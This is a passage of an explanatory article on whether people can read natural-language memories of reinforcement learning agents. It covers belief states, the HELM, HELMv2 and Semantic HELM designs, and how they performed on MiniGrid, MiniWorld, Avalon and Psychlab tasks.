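# Natural-language memory for reinforcement learning agents: can people read what an agent remembers and why it acts?

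## What does an agent remember, and why can people not normally read it?

In reinforcement learning, a natural-language memory is a record of the past that an agent keeps in words. Most agents store their memory as long lists of numbers, which the agent can use but people cannot interpret. Researchers who use words instead hope that people can read the memory and perhaps work out why the agent acts as it does.

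Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent (the program that learns) interacts with an environment, which might be a game, a simulated building or a real robot's surroundings. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as an image or a line of text, and picks an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent's rule for picking actions is called its policy. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights (its tunable numbers) so that actions leading to more reward in the long run become more likely.

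A chess program that sees the board hardly needs to know how the pieces got there, apart from a few details such as castling rights. But a single observation often leaves out something that matters for the next action, and the environment is then called partially observable. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, use the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. A robot that reacts only to its latest observation does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Some randomness helps a little because it keeps the robot from repeating the same mistake forever, but to do really well the robot has to remember where it has been.

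### The corridor task

MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, has a task that is a very simple version of this problem. Its maintainers describe the task in Farama Foundation's *Memory*. The agent starts in a small room that contains an object, say a ball. A narrow hallway leads from the room to a split, with a ball on one side and a key on the other. The agent has to go to the object that matches the one in the first room.

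The agent never sees the whole map at once. It observes a square of 7 by 7 tiles and the direction it is facing. Three numbers describe each tile: the kind of object, its colour and the state of any door. Reaching the right object gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so an agent that succeeds after a tenth of the allowed steps gets 0.91. If the agent reaches the wrong object or runs out of steps, the episode (one run of the task) ends with a reward of zero.

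*Semantic HELM* (Paischer, Adler and colleagues, 2023), one of the main attempts at a memory made of words, used a version of the task in which the agent cannot see the first object and the objects at the end at the same time. At the split, the agent sees the same view of a ball and a key whether it started next to a ball or next to a key. Without a memory, it will be right about half the time, whatever rule it follows there.

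Researchers use this to check whether a task needs memory. They train a second agent, called a memory-less baseline, in the same way but give it only the current observation. If it does as well as the agent with a memory, the task didn't need one. This is true of quite a few partially observable tasks, but not of the corridor.

### How much of the past does an agent need?

The brute-force solution is to store every observation and action. The record grows with each step, and most of it is useless. For example, what the corridor wall looked like at step nine doesn't help the agent decide which way to turn at the end.

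A much smaller record can do the same job. Suppose that the agent keeps a probability for each situation the world might be in, and revises those probabilities after every step. Kaelbling and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state, *b*. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the new probability of a situation *s′* is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

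Here *T(s, a, s′)* is the probability that action *a* turns situation *s* into *s′*, and *O(s′, a, o)* is the probability of observing *o* once the world is in *s′*. The sum carries the old probabilities over to the situations the action could have led to. Multiplying by *O* then gives more weight to the situations that fit what the agent has just seen, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

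If an agent has computed its belief state correctly, further detail about the past would not add information about the present situation or help the agent earn more reward. Kaelbling and colleagues credit this result to earlier work, including Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). The result holds because the formula uses only the old belief, the last action and the new observation. Two agents with different pasts but the same belief face the same odds for everything that comes next, and the same action is best for both.

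Their best-known illustration has just two hypotheses. An agent stands in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. It can open a door (+10 for the prize, −100 for the tiger) or pay 1 to listen, and listening points to the correct side 85% of the time. It starts at 0.5 for each side. If it hears the tiger on the left, the probability of "left" becomes

(0.85 × 0.5) ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

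If the agent hears the tiger on the left again, the same calculation gives 0.7225 ÷ (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97. A sound from the right would then bring the probability back to 0.85, so the agent would hold the same belief after these three sounds as it did after the first.

The exact probability matters here. Say that the agent has one decision left. Opening the right-hand door at 0.85 has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than paying 1 to listen. At 0.97 the expected reward is about +6.7, and the agent should open the door. A memory that held only the sentence "the tiger is probably on the left" would be true in both cases and would not be enough to choose between them. Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point about keeping only the most likely situation: an agent also has to take its own uncertainty into account. On the other hand, the necessary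 record can be tiny. When the game goes on indefinitely, the best policy from a standing start is to listen until one side is two sounds ahead of the other, so a running count will do. (If listening is right only 65% of the time, the lead has to be five.)

An agent can also learn from not seeing something. In another of their examples, a robot is on a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. The robot starts with a probability of one third on each ordinary square, steps east and does not see the goal. Its belief is now 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After another step east without seeing the goal, these become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot is probably at the eastern end, even though all its observations have been identical.

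In the simpler case of the corridor, the agent starts by assigning a probability of 0.5 each to "the first object is a ball" and "the first object is a key". When it sees a ball, the probabilities become 1 and 0. Every later view of the hallway is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the probabilities don't change before the split. The agent needs only one bit from the first room, which records whether the object was a ball or a key.

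The theory has limits. Kara and Yüksel (2024) state in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* that the belief is sufficient for problems with a fixed end and for a large class of endless problems in which later outcomes count for less. The formula also requires *T* and *O*, which a learning agent usually doesn't have. Even when both are known, Rodriguez, Parr and Koller point out that computing or even writing down the full belief is intractable for large problems. A 3D game, for example, has far too many possible situations to list. So in practice agents learn an approximate memory, and nobody specifies what goes into it.

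### Memory as a list of numbers

A neural network carries information from one step to the next in a hidden state, a list of numbers (a vector) often several hundred long. If preserving the difference between a ball and a key leads to more reward, training gradually adjusts the network's weights towards preserving it.

The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, rewrites its vectors at every step. It uses the new observation and the previous hidden state to compute gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. Each stored number *c* becomes *f* × *c* + *i* × *g*, where the gate *f* sets how much of the old value stays, *g* is a candidate new value, and the gate *i* sets how much of *g* is added. Another gate controls how much of the result reaches the rest of the network. After 20 steps, about 82% of the old value remains if *f* is 0.99, but less than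 a millionth remains if *f* is 0.5. A trace of the ball can therefore survive the walk down the corridor if the network learns to keep *f* close to 1.

A Transformer keeps vectors for many earlier steps instead of compressing the past into a single vector. It compares the current step with each of these vectors and takes an average weighted by how well they match. At the split, a well-trained Transformer could put most of the weight on the steps when the ball was in view.

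Transformers are also the standard design for language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token. A token is a word or piece of a word that the model treats as one unit. Inside the model, each token has an embedding, a vector that represents it. Images and whole texts can have embeddings too. In *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2022) gave an agent a frozen language model as its memory. A frozen model is a pretrained network whose weights stay fixed while the agent learns. This one has 18 layers of 1,024 units and, in their experiments, a register that spans 512 steps and holds more than nine million numbers when full. People still can't read this memory, because the observations go in as arbitrary blends of token embeddings and the history comes out as a vector.

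If a researcher prints an LSTM's hidden state at the split and it begins 0.31, −0.82, 0.07, she can't tell from those numbers whether the agent remembers a ball or a key. The numbers have no labels, and training doesn't add any, because reward depends on what the agent does and doesn't constrain which numbers stand for what. If she flips the sign of everything one unit of a trained LSTM stores, and flips the matching weights that write to it and read from it, the agent behaves exactly as before, but 0.31 is now −0.31. Reordering the units along with their weights doesn't change behaviour either. The ball also may not have a unit of its own, since the difference between ball and key can be spread as small shifts across hundreds of numbers that also carry the agent's position and heading.

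### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

A researcher can still investigate what the vector stores. For example, they can run thousands of episodes, half with a ball and half with a key, and train a second program to guess the object from the vector. This is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one added after the system is built, and it is only as reliable as the second program. Paischer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most interpretability work on reinforcement learning uses post-hoc explanations.

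The alternative is to build the system so that people can read one of the parts it runs on. Paischer and colleagues prefer this, though they concede that it often means a simpler model and a weaker agent. They compromise by making only the memory readable. It stores words for what the agent sees, and the rest of the system is an ordinary network. A frozen language model still turns the stored words back into a vector before the policy uses them, so a person can read the memory without knowing what information the policy takes from it.

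### Three tests for a memory in words

Even when an agent stores its memory as text, we still need to check whether a person can understand the text, whether it is accurate and includes whatever matters for the next action, and whether the agent acts on it, so that a different text would lead to different behaviour. This dependence of action on memory is usually called faithfulness.

A memory can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Paischer and colleagues found that in the corridor task, their agent mostly stored the ball as the word "miner" and the key as "narrow". Anyone can read those words, but they describe the room incorrectly, and a person relying on them would not know there was a ball. The agent still learned the task, because it only needed a different word for each object. Those words were its only record of the first room, so its success is good evidence that it used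 them.

An agent's memory might read "I left a small room and walked down a grey corridor", which is clear and true but useless at the split because it leaves out the object. Another agent might correctly store "the first object was a ball" but turn left every time. In about half of all episodes, it will look as if it consults its memory. We can test whether it does by changing only "ball" to "key" in the stored text and seeing whether the agent then goes to the key.

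The same edit would expose a subtler case, in which an agent has a hidden state as well as its notes. The agent might store information about the ball in the hidden state and use that to choose correctly every time. It could also write an accurate sentence about the ball in its notes, but that sentence would have no effect on its actions.

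## How can what an agent sees be stored as words?

Between 2022 and 2023, Paischer and colleagues in Linz, Austria, built three agents that pass their past observations through a frozen language model. A language model takes token embeddings as input, while an agent in a game sees pixels, so each agent needs a way to convert pixels into embeddings. Only the third, Semantic HELM, does this by first turning what it sees into words, but the earlier two help explain its design.

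### HELM: a random blend of tokens

Paischer and colleagues called their first design HELM, for History comprEssion via Language Models. It uses a fixed random translation, which they named FrozenHopfield, to turn images into token embeddings. They didn't train a network to do this because every training update would have had to send corrections back through the entire language model, which takes a lot of computation.

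It starts from a greyscale version of the image, written out as one long list of pixel values, $o_t$. Multiplying this list by a matrix of random numbers, $P$, gives a vector as long as a token embedding. The researchers draw $P$ once and never change it. The agent then blends the token embeddings according to how well each one matches that vector:

$$x_t = E^{\top}\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta\, E P o_t)$$

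Each row of $E$ is the embedding of one token, so $E P o_t$ is a list of more than 260,000 scores, one per token. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying $E^{\top}$ by these weights gives the weighted average of all the embeddings. The result, $x_t$, goes into the language model as if it were the embedding of a token.

The number $\beta$ controls how evenly the tokens are blended. Suppose there were only three tokens, with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. With $\beta$ = 1, their weights would be 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so $x_t$ would be close to a plain average. With $\beta$ = 100, the first token would get more than 99.99% of the weight.

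The language model is TransformerXL, which has 257 million weights and learned from Wikipedia articles. It keeps the internal vectors from earlier steps in a register, $c$, so the agent has to feed in only one new input at each step:

$$h_t = \mathrm{LM}(c_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The vector $h_t$ is HELM's summary of the episode so far.

To read any of this, the best a person could do is look up the token closest to each $x_t$. The researchers did so for one episode and found, for example, that the closest token was "recollection" whenever the agent stood in front of a closed door. They describe these labels as not meaningful. This is because the random numbers in $P$ determine which token a door lands near, so a new draw of $P$ could put it near a different token.

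The labels are consistent because a random projection roughly preserves the distances between images. Similar views therefore produce similar inputs, which give the language model a usable code for what the agent has seen. A researcher could compile a dictionary for this code (door = recollection), but would have to start again with each new $P$. At low values of $\beta$, she couldn't look up a single token because the input is a blend of thousands.

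### HELMv2: a meaningful image vector in the wrong coordinates

Preserving distances also keeps small differences small. In the corridor task, the views of a green ball and a green key differ by only a few pixels. In *Toward Semantic History Compression for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Paischer, Adler and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the input vectors HELM produces from these two views. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was 0.99 when $\beta$ was 1, 10 or 100, and 0.97 when $\beta$ was 1,000.

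Raising $\beta$ further doesn't solve the problem. At very high values the blend becomes the single closest token, but the ball and the key got different tokens only about 10% of the time. The researchers call this representation collapse. If the language model gets practically the same input for both objects, the policy has very little chance of telling them apart later.

Their fix, HELMv2, uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model from OpenAI. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and texts into vectors of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how CLIP was trained on 400 million images paired with texts from the internet. During training, CLIP receives a batch of images and texts and predicts which belong together. Training adjusts its weights to move each image's vector towards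 the vector of its own text and away from the vectors of the other texts. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) calls the result a joint embedding space for vision and language. In that space, a photo of a dog should lie closer to "a photo of a dog" than to "a photo of a bus".

HELMv2 uses only the image half. CLIP turns the observation into a vector $z$, and the agent then rescales each coordinate $i$ of that vector:

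$$x_i = \sigma_{E,i}\,\frac{z_i - \mu_{B,i}}{\sigma_{B,i}} + \mu_{E,i}$$

Here $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are the mean and standard deviation of that coordinate over a batch of images from the environment, and $\mu_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the same statistics for the language model's token embeddings. As an invented example, suppose a coordinate has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01 over the batch, and its value is 0.03 for the ball and 0.01 for the key. If the token embeddings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in that coordinate, the ball's value becomes +0.5 and the key's becomes −0.5. The difference between them grows from 0.02 to 1, which is as large as a typical difference between tokens.

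In the real measurements, the similarity between ball and key fell to 0.83 when the researchers rescaled CLIP vectors, but stayed at 0.99 when they rescaled randomly projected pixels, so rescaling alone wasn't enough. They attribute HELMv2's success in the corridor to CLIP's ability to tell images apart, not to the meaning in its vectors. An image encoder trained on labelled photos, without captions, worked at least as well there.

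HELMv2's memory isn't readable, even though CLIP's vectors carry meaning, because nobody trained CLIP and TransformerXL together. The 37th coordinate of one has nothing to do with the 37th coordinate of the other, and matching their means and spreads doesn't change that. If we rescaled a list of temperatures to have the same mean and spread as a list of rents, the numbers would look like rents, but nobody could learn from them what a flat costs.

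In the 2022 paper, Paischer and colleagues tested how much meaning HELMv2's translation loses. They passed 1,000 photos with human-written captions through the translation and ranked tokens by how close they were to each result. They then found the position of the first token that appeared in a caption and averaged 1 ÷ position over all the photos, so a perfect score would be 1. HELMv2 scored 0.018, and a random ranking scored 0.016. With the same image encoder, CLIP's own space, before the rescaling, scored 0.51. So the meaning in CLIP's output is lost before the vector reaches the language model. In the notes to its published code, the group (ml-jku) also describes the mappings of both HELM and HELMv2 as arbitrary.

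The same paper describes an intermediate method, which uses the 5,285 tokens that CLIP and TransformerXL have in common as reference points to rotate one space onto the other. This scored 0.35 on the photo test, far better than chance. But the language model still received a rotated image vector, which only lies near some words.

### Semantic HELM: looking up the nearest word

Semantic HELM uses CLIP to find the words that best fit an image and passes on only those words, so it doesn't need to translate between the two spaces.

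The researchers first make a list, $V$, of the tokens that CLIP and the language model share. This ensures that each retrieved word is exactly one token for the language model. The list also limits what the agent can store. If it has 5,285 entries, as in the 2022 count, it covers only about 2% of TransformerXL's vocabulary, and the agent has to store any object whose name isn't on the list under another name.

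They then give every token on the list a CLIP vector. CLIP learned from captions, and a bare word makes a strange caption, so the researchers put each token $v$ after several short prompts, embed the resulting phrases and take the average:

$$\mathrm{embed}(v) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \mathrm{CLIP}_{\text{text}}(p + v)$$

Here $P$ is the set of prompts, no longer a random matrix, and $p + v$ means the prompt followed by the token. The prompts depend on the environment, and for Avalon, a 3D survival game, they include "a screenshot of a" and "a biome containing many". Paischer and colleagues chose these because their first attempts at retrieval kept returning the words "screenshot" and "biome", which fit almost any picture from the game. When every candidate phrase contains such a word, the word no longer gives any candidate an advantage. Prompts made almost no difference for MiniGrid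 and for MiniWorld, a set of simple 3D worlds, so the researchers left them out. All this happens once, before the agent takes its first step.

During an episode, CLIP's image encoder turns each observation into a vector. The agent compares this vector with the vector of every token on the list, again by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{cossim}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

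It keeps the $k$ tokens with the highest similarity:

$$S^{*} = \underset{v \in V}{\mathrm{top}\text{-}k}\;\, \mathrm{cossim}\big(\mathrm{embed}(v),\, \mathrm{CLIP}_{\text{image}}(o_t)\big)$$

An invented example with two coordinates shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that the agent is looking at a ball, that CLIP turns the image into (0.6, 0.8), and that there are three tokens on the list: "ball" at (0.8, 0.6), "key" at (1, 0) and "miner" at (0.5, 0.866). These vectors all have length 1, so each similarity is just the sum of the products:

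- "ball": 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
- "key": 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60
- "miner": 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.866 ≈ 0.99

If $k$ is 1, the agent stores "miner" and does not store the right word, even though that word was on the list and scored well.

Real similarities are much lower than these. For the corridor images in the 2022 paper, even the best-fitting words only reached about 0.2. CLIP's image and text vectors don't line up perfectly, a problem known as the modality gap, and few of the web pictures CLIP learned from look like MiniGrid. But retrieval depends only on the order of the scores, so the agent stores the top-scoring word even if it fits poorly.

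In the last step, the language model looks up the retrieved token in its own embedding table, just as it would for a word in a sentence. It never receives the CLIP vector, so the two models no longer need vectors of the same length, and researchers can swap in a different CLIP-like model. The agent also discards the similarity score. "Miner" enters the memory as the same word whether it scored 0.99 or 0.2, and "ball" at 0.96 doesn't enter at all. This kind of memory therefore can't record how sure the agent is, which the agent needed to know in the tiger problem.

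### How many words per image?

The researchers choose $k$ before training. In the invented example, $k$ = 2 would store both "miner" and "ball", so a person reading the memory would at least see the right word next to the wrong one. With $k$ = 3, the memory would also contain "key", although there was no key. A larger $k$ can also help the agent tell objects apart. If two objects have the same closest word but different second-closest words, their stored words would be identical with $k$ = 1 but different with $k$ = 2.

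Storing more words per image shortens the memory, because TransformerXL's register holds a fixed number of tokens. For Avalon, the researchers tried $k$ = 1, 2 and 4 words per image. They had noticed that consecutive images mostly produce the same words, so they also tried having the memory take in only every third, fifth or tenth image. One of their settings combined a register of 256 tokens with every third image. This memory reaches back 768 steps with one word per image and 192 steps with four. Anything the agent sees only in skipped images never enters the memory.

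Single tokens also leave out how objects are arranged. If a ball lies to the left of a key, the tokens may be just "ball" and "key". The memory doesn't record the agent's own actions either. In Avalon, the agent also senses its energy level, but only the camera images go into the memory, so a reader can't look up how much energy the agent had a minute ago.

### Where a person has to stop reading

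At the split in the corridor, the policy has to know which object is on the left, and the tokens can't tell it. Semantic HELM therefore has a second route for the current image. A convolutional network, the standard kind of network for images, turns the current observation into a vector. The agent joins this vector to the memory vector $h_t$, and the policy chooses an action from the combination:

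$$a_t \sim \pi\big([\,h_t\,;\ \mathrm{CNN}(o_t)\,]\big)$$

Reward is used to train only the convolutional network, the policy's own small layers, and a part that estimates future reward during training. Everything on the memory side stays frozen.

| Part of Semantic HELM | Learns from reward? | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's image encoder | No | No |
| List of candidate tokens | No | Yes |
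| Tokens retrieved at each step | No | Yes |
| TransformerXL and its output, $h_t$ | No | No |
| Convolutional network for the current image | Yes | No |
| Policy and reward estimate | Yes | No |

The readable part is a list of words, but the agent doesn't reread that list when it reaches the split. The language model turned "miner" into vectors many steps earlier and stored them in its register, and it now combines them with the vectors for every later word to produce $h_t$. A researcher can see that "miner" went in, but not how much of it is left in $h_t$ after thirty words about the hallway, or whether the policy uses what is left.

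The researchers tried to make the current image readable too by replacing the trained convolutional network with CLIP. The agent did worse, and they concluded that the part that processes the current image has to learn task-specific features.

The language model is frozen and receives only the retrieved tokens, and the convolutional network receives only the current image. The past can therefore influence the next action only through the stored text, apart from traces left in the world, such as a door the agent opened earlier. This text bottleneck makes the list more than a commentary. It also makes the editing test from the corridor easy to set up. A researcher can change "miner" to "narrow" in the list, run the language model on it again and give the policy the new vector.

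### The cost of running a language model at every step

Freezing the language model saves a lot of computation. Training doesn't update its 257 million weights or pass gradients through it, and the algorithm can reuse the stored vectors $h_t$ when it goes over a batch of experience several times. But the agent still has to run CLIP's image encoder and the language model as it plays, and reinforcement learning takes a great many steps.

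On Psychlab, a set of memory and perception tests for agents, a run of 10 million steps took two days on a single GTX 1080 Ti, an older consumer graphics card. That is about 58 steps per second in total across 64 parallel copies of the environment. On Avalon, the same number of steps took around 15 hours on the much faster A100, or roughly 185 steps per second. These times include simulation and training as well as the language model. Paischer and colleagues say their agent still needs less time than DreamerV2, a strong agent that learns a model of its environment, but they list speed as a limitation. They suggest training a smaller network to imitate the language model and using the smaller network to collect experience.

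### Could captions replace single words?

A full sentence could express relations that a handful of tokens can't, such as "there is a ball to the left of the key". Paischer and colleagues inspected captions from BLIP-2, a ready-made captioning system, but didn't train an agent on them. In the corridor, BLIP-2's captions had the right colours and shapes but combined them wrongly, describing a green square where there was none. For an image from Avalon, a caption put a frog on top of a rock that was actually beside it. The captions thus got relations wrong, which are the main thing a sentence could add. They also varied in length, so the researchers couldn't control how fast the memory would fill up. In 2023 they named full captions as future work.

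Captioners have improved since then, but even an accurate caption leaves things out. *RAVEN* (2026) describes a memory for robots that search and navigate, and gives the example of a captioner that might caption a picture of chicken thighs as "meat in a refrigerator". If someone later asks the robot for chicken thighs, a search of its stored captions can fail to find them. For this reason, RAVEN stores image embeddings, which keep more detail but which people can't read. The researchers chose a small captioning model partly for its cost, and a better one might have mentioned the chicken, but any captioner has to describe an image before anyone knows which details will matter.

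Several later systems are close to a caption memory but not quite one. *Gym-V* (2026) trained agents with reinforcement learning on four visual puzzles and games, with and without a caption next to the current image. The captions helped in all four. In a puzzle about finding the longest path, the agent with only the image made little progress, while the agent with captions came close to the best possible score. This is good evidence that text can give an agent information that it struggles to extract from pixels. However, the captions described only the present, so the experiment did not test how well they would work as a record of the past.

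Other agents write the descriptions themselves. *VAGEN* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train vision-language models, which take both images and text, to describe the current situation and predict the next one before they act. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), similar models write down their beliefs as short claims with words for how certain they are, which Semantic HELM's tokens lack. But these written beliefs don't serve as the agents' memory, because at every turn the agents receive all their earlier observations and actions again, without their earlier reasoning.

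Some systems do store the past as text. *HeLM* (2026), a separate method from Semantic HELM, keeps a robot's history as short pieces of text about meaningful events. With seven subtasks in a row, the robot succeeded in 100% of trials when it had to press a button a set number of times, and in 88% when it had to press buttons in order. *Memory-Augmented Vision-Language Agents for Persistent and Semantically Consistent Object Captioning* (2026) gives each object a text entry with its position, its captions and how often it received each one. If an agent called something a ball nine times and an orange once, the memory keeps both counts, which gives a reader some idea of how reliable the label is. Both systems are closer to what Paischer and colleagues had in mind, but neither paper compares the same agent trained with Semantic HELM's tokens and with captions in their place.

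MiniGrid would be a convenient place to try this because it already lists the object and colour on every tile, so a simple program can write accurate captions. *From Actions to Words* (2025) used such a program to describe what trained agents saw and did, then had a language model summarise their behaviour. The agents never received the sentences, so the summaries are post-hoc explanations. The missing experiment is to give an agent the same kind of sentences as its only record of the past, train it with reward, and compare it with an agent that stores "miner" and "narrow".

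## On which tasks was this memory tested, and how did it do?

In tests by Paischer and colleagues in 2023, Semantic HELM learned two tasks that clearly require memory, and did so at least as well as any agent they compared it with. It performed about as well as strong competitors on most other tasks, but those are poor tests of memory because an agent without memory can solve them too.

Reinforcement learning results vary a lot from run to run, so the researchers trained each agent several times with different random numbers, called seeds. They usually report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. They also set a limit on the number of steps, and many of their comparisons are about which agent learns more within that limit. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard learning algorithm, to train the LSTM agent,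 the memory-less baseline and every version of HELM.

### HELM's first tests

Paischer and colleagues first tested the original HELM, with its random translation from pixels to tokens, on RandomMaze. The agent starts at a random place in a maze between 5 and 25 squares wide, sees the 9 by 9 squares around it, and has to reach the lower right corner. It gets 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 at every step. If it bumps into a wall, it loses 1 point and the episode ends. After 2 million steps and with 30 seeds, HELM scored 0.185, compared with 0.05 for an agent with an LSTM and 0.16 for an agent without memory.

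HELM clearly beat the LSTM agent, but it led the memory-less agent by only 0.025, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.145 to 0.225 for HELM and 0.125 to 0.195 for the memory-less agent). The LSTM agent did worse than the memory-less agent, probably because it had to learn what to remember while learning how to act. A weak LSTM baseline can therefore make a memory look more useful than it is.

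In KeyCorridor, a MiniGrid task, the agent has to find a key behind a closed door, unlock another door and pick up the object behind it. After 500,000 steps, across 30 seeds, HELM did significantly better than the LSTM agent and the memory-less agent, although the memory-less agent solved the task in some runs.

The researchers also gave the memory-less agent random numbers in place of the language model output that HELM receives, and its performance improved. They think the noise acted as regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting too closely to limited data. A code for the current step number helped even more. HELM still learned faster than both of these agents, but an agent can evidently gain part of HELM's lead over the plain memory-less agent without remembering anything about the maze.

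The largest test used Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. Six of the games have a memory mode, with bigger levels and often a restricted view. The researchers trained the agents for 25 million steps with 10 seeds. HELM significantly outscored the LSTM agent in four games and the memory-less agent in four, though not the same four. Averaged over all six games, its lead over the LSTM agent was significant (p = 0.022), but its lead over the memory-less agent was not (p = 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05).

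Two details suggest that these scores don't measure memory alone. In dodgeball, the player shoots a room full of enemies and then has to find the way back to a platform. The memory-less agent scored highest because no agent got as far as the way back, the only part that needs memory. In jumper and heist, the LSTM agent and the memory-less agent both scored lower than an agent trained on blacked-out images, so a lack of memory can't have been their only problem. The researchers suspect that the games' decorative backgrounds misled these two agents.

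### Semantic HELM in grid worlds

Paischer and colleagues trained Semantic HELM on the same six MiniGrid tasks they had used for HELM, again with 30 seeds. DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, learned much faster than the other agents. By the end of training, DreamerV3, HELMv2 and Semantic HELM had about the same score.

The researchers also found that a memory-less agent can solve all six tasks. A year earlier they had counted only five, excluding KeyCorridor because their memory-less agent had stalled there at a low score. A memory-less agent's failure may therefore mean that the task needs memory, or that the agent needs more training or better settings.

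MiniGrid-Memory, the corridor task, requires memory because the view at the split never reveals the answer, so we don't need a failed training run to show this. Semantic HELM did as well as DreamerV3 here and learned faster and more steadily. The LSTM agent didn't learn to use its memory within the budget of 2 million steps and needed about 5 million to solve the task.

This is a good result because making the memory readable did not reduce performance, but the test is small: the agent only has to remember one bit.

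### Semantic HELM in 3D worlds

The eight MiniWorld tasks take place in simple 3D rooms and mazes. In one, the agent collects medical kits in a room filled with acid. In another, it has to put a red box next to a yellow one, and in several others it has to find an object in a maze. With 30 seeds, Semantic HELM scored about the same as HELMv2, whose memory people can't read, and DreamerV2 beat both. DreamerV3 did surprisingly badly, only matching the agent without memory. The researchers suspect that its settings didn't suit these tasks, so its low score is weak evidence about its memory.

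Semantic HELM learned faster than the memory-less agent, but the memory-less agent could in principle solve all eight tasks. In TMaze, for example, the agent walks to a T-junction and has to go to an object at one of its two ends. Unlike in the corridor task, the agent can look both ways at the junction, so it doesn't have to remember a clue from the start.

Avalon, the 3D survival game, is much richer. The agent eats, hunts, climbs and avoids predators across 16 kinds of task, and it gains reward when its energy rises. The researchers trained five agents for 10 million steps and tested them in 1,000 new worlds. They then trained the agent without memory for 50 million steps and compared it with published results from Avalon's creators. Scores are relative to human players' performance.

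| Agent | Steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 10 million | 0.143 |
| HELMv2 | 10 million | 0.145 |
| Memory-less agent | 10 million | 0.146 |
| Semantic HELM | 10 million | 0.155 |
| DreamerV2 | 10 million | 0.168 |
| Memory-less agent, trained by Avalon's creators | 50 million | 0.165 |
| DreamerV2, trained by Avalon's creators | 50 million | 0.199 |
| Memory-less agent, trained by Paischer and colleagues | 50 million | 0.200 |
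| IMPALA (an agent with memory), trained by Avalon's creators | 50 million | 0.203 |

On Avalon, Semantic HELM led the memory-less agent by 0.009 at 10 million steps, a difference that was not statistically significant. At 50 million steps, the memory-less agent matched the agents with memory. The researchers conclude that Avalon doesn't require memory.

The two memory-less agents at 50 million steps used the same algorithm, but one team's agent scored 0.165 and the other's scored 0.200. That difference of 0.035 is about four times Semantic HELM's lead over the memory-less agent, so how a team trains an agent can matter more here than whether the agent has a memory.

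Memory could still help in Avalon. On "find" and "navigate", where one would expect memory to be useful, every agent scored below 0.01 at 10 million steps. As in dodgeball, the agents may not have been good enough to reach the point where remembering something would help. The researchers also didn't train Semantic HELM itself for 50 million steps.

### Continuous recognition, and the claim of learning 100 times faster

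The most demanding memory test was continuous recognition, one of the eight tasks in Psychlab. The agent faces a simulated monitor that displays one object after another. It has to swipe one way if it has seen the object earlier in the episode and the other way if it hasn't. Each correct answer earns 1 point. An episode lasts about 2,000 steps, and the agent usually has to remember up to 50 objects.

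An agent that always swipes in the same direction scores around 30, so only a higher score is evidence of memory. Paischer and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million steps with 5 seeds. Semantic HELM scored significantly higher than all the others. Of those, which included two versions of Dreamer, only HELMv2 scored above 30. The researchers left out the memory-less baseline because an agent can't tell from the current image whether an object has appeared before.

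This is the best evidence that Semantic HELM's words are useful as a memory. HELMv2 also uses CLIP and the same kind of frozen language model, so the large gap between the two suggests that retrieving words helped. But the result comes from only five seeds and a single task, which suits the design unusually well because the monitor displays objects one at a time and a single word is often enough to identify each.

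The paper's abstract goes further and claims that Semantic HELM learns about 100 times faster than earlier methods. This figure comes from dividing the billions of steps that other research groups needed by Semantic HELM's 10 million. It is a valid measure of learning speed only if both agents end up equally good. The researchers concede that they couldn't check this, because the earlier papers report scores relative to human performance and the data needed for a comparison aren't public.

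To see how much this could matter, suppose that Semantic HELM reached 50 points after 10 million steps and then stopped improving, while an earlier agent reached 50 points after 40 million steps and 70 points after a billion. Semantic HELM would be four times as fast at reaching 50 points but would never reach 70. The true factor could also be larger than 100, if the earlier agents needed billions of steps to reach 50 points.

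The step counts also leave out pretraining. Semantic HELM starts with two pretrained models, CLIP and TransformerXL. This is a sensible way to reduce training, but it means that the memories being compared didn't both start from scratch. The experiments support the narrower claim that Semantic HELM learned more in 10 million steps than the other agents the researchers trained themselves.

No other group appears to have published a replication of these results, although Paischer and colleagues have released their code. A replication would be most valuable for continuous recognition because so much depends on those five seeds.

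### Which parts of the design matter?

To find out why Semantic HELM works, the researchers replaced one part at a time and trained each altered agent on MiniGrid-Memory, mostly with 30 seeds. In one experiment they removed the meaning of the words, and performance fell sharply. In the others they changed the architecture.

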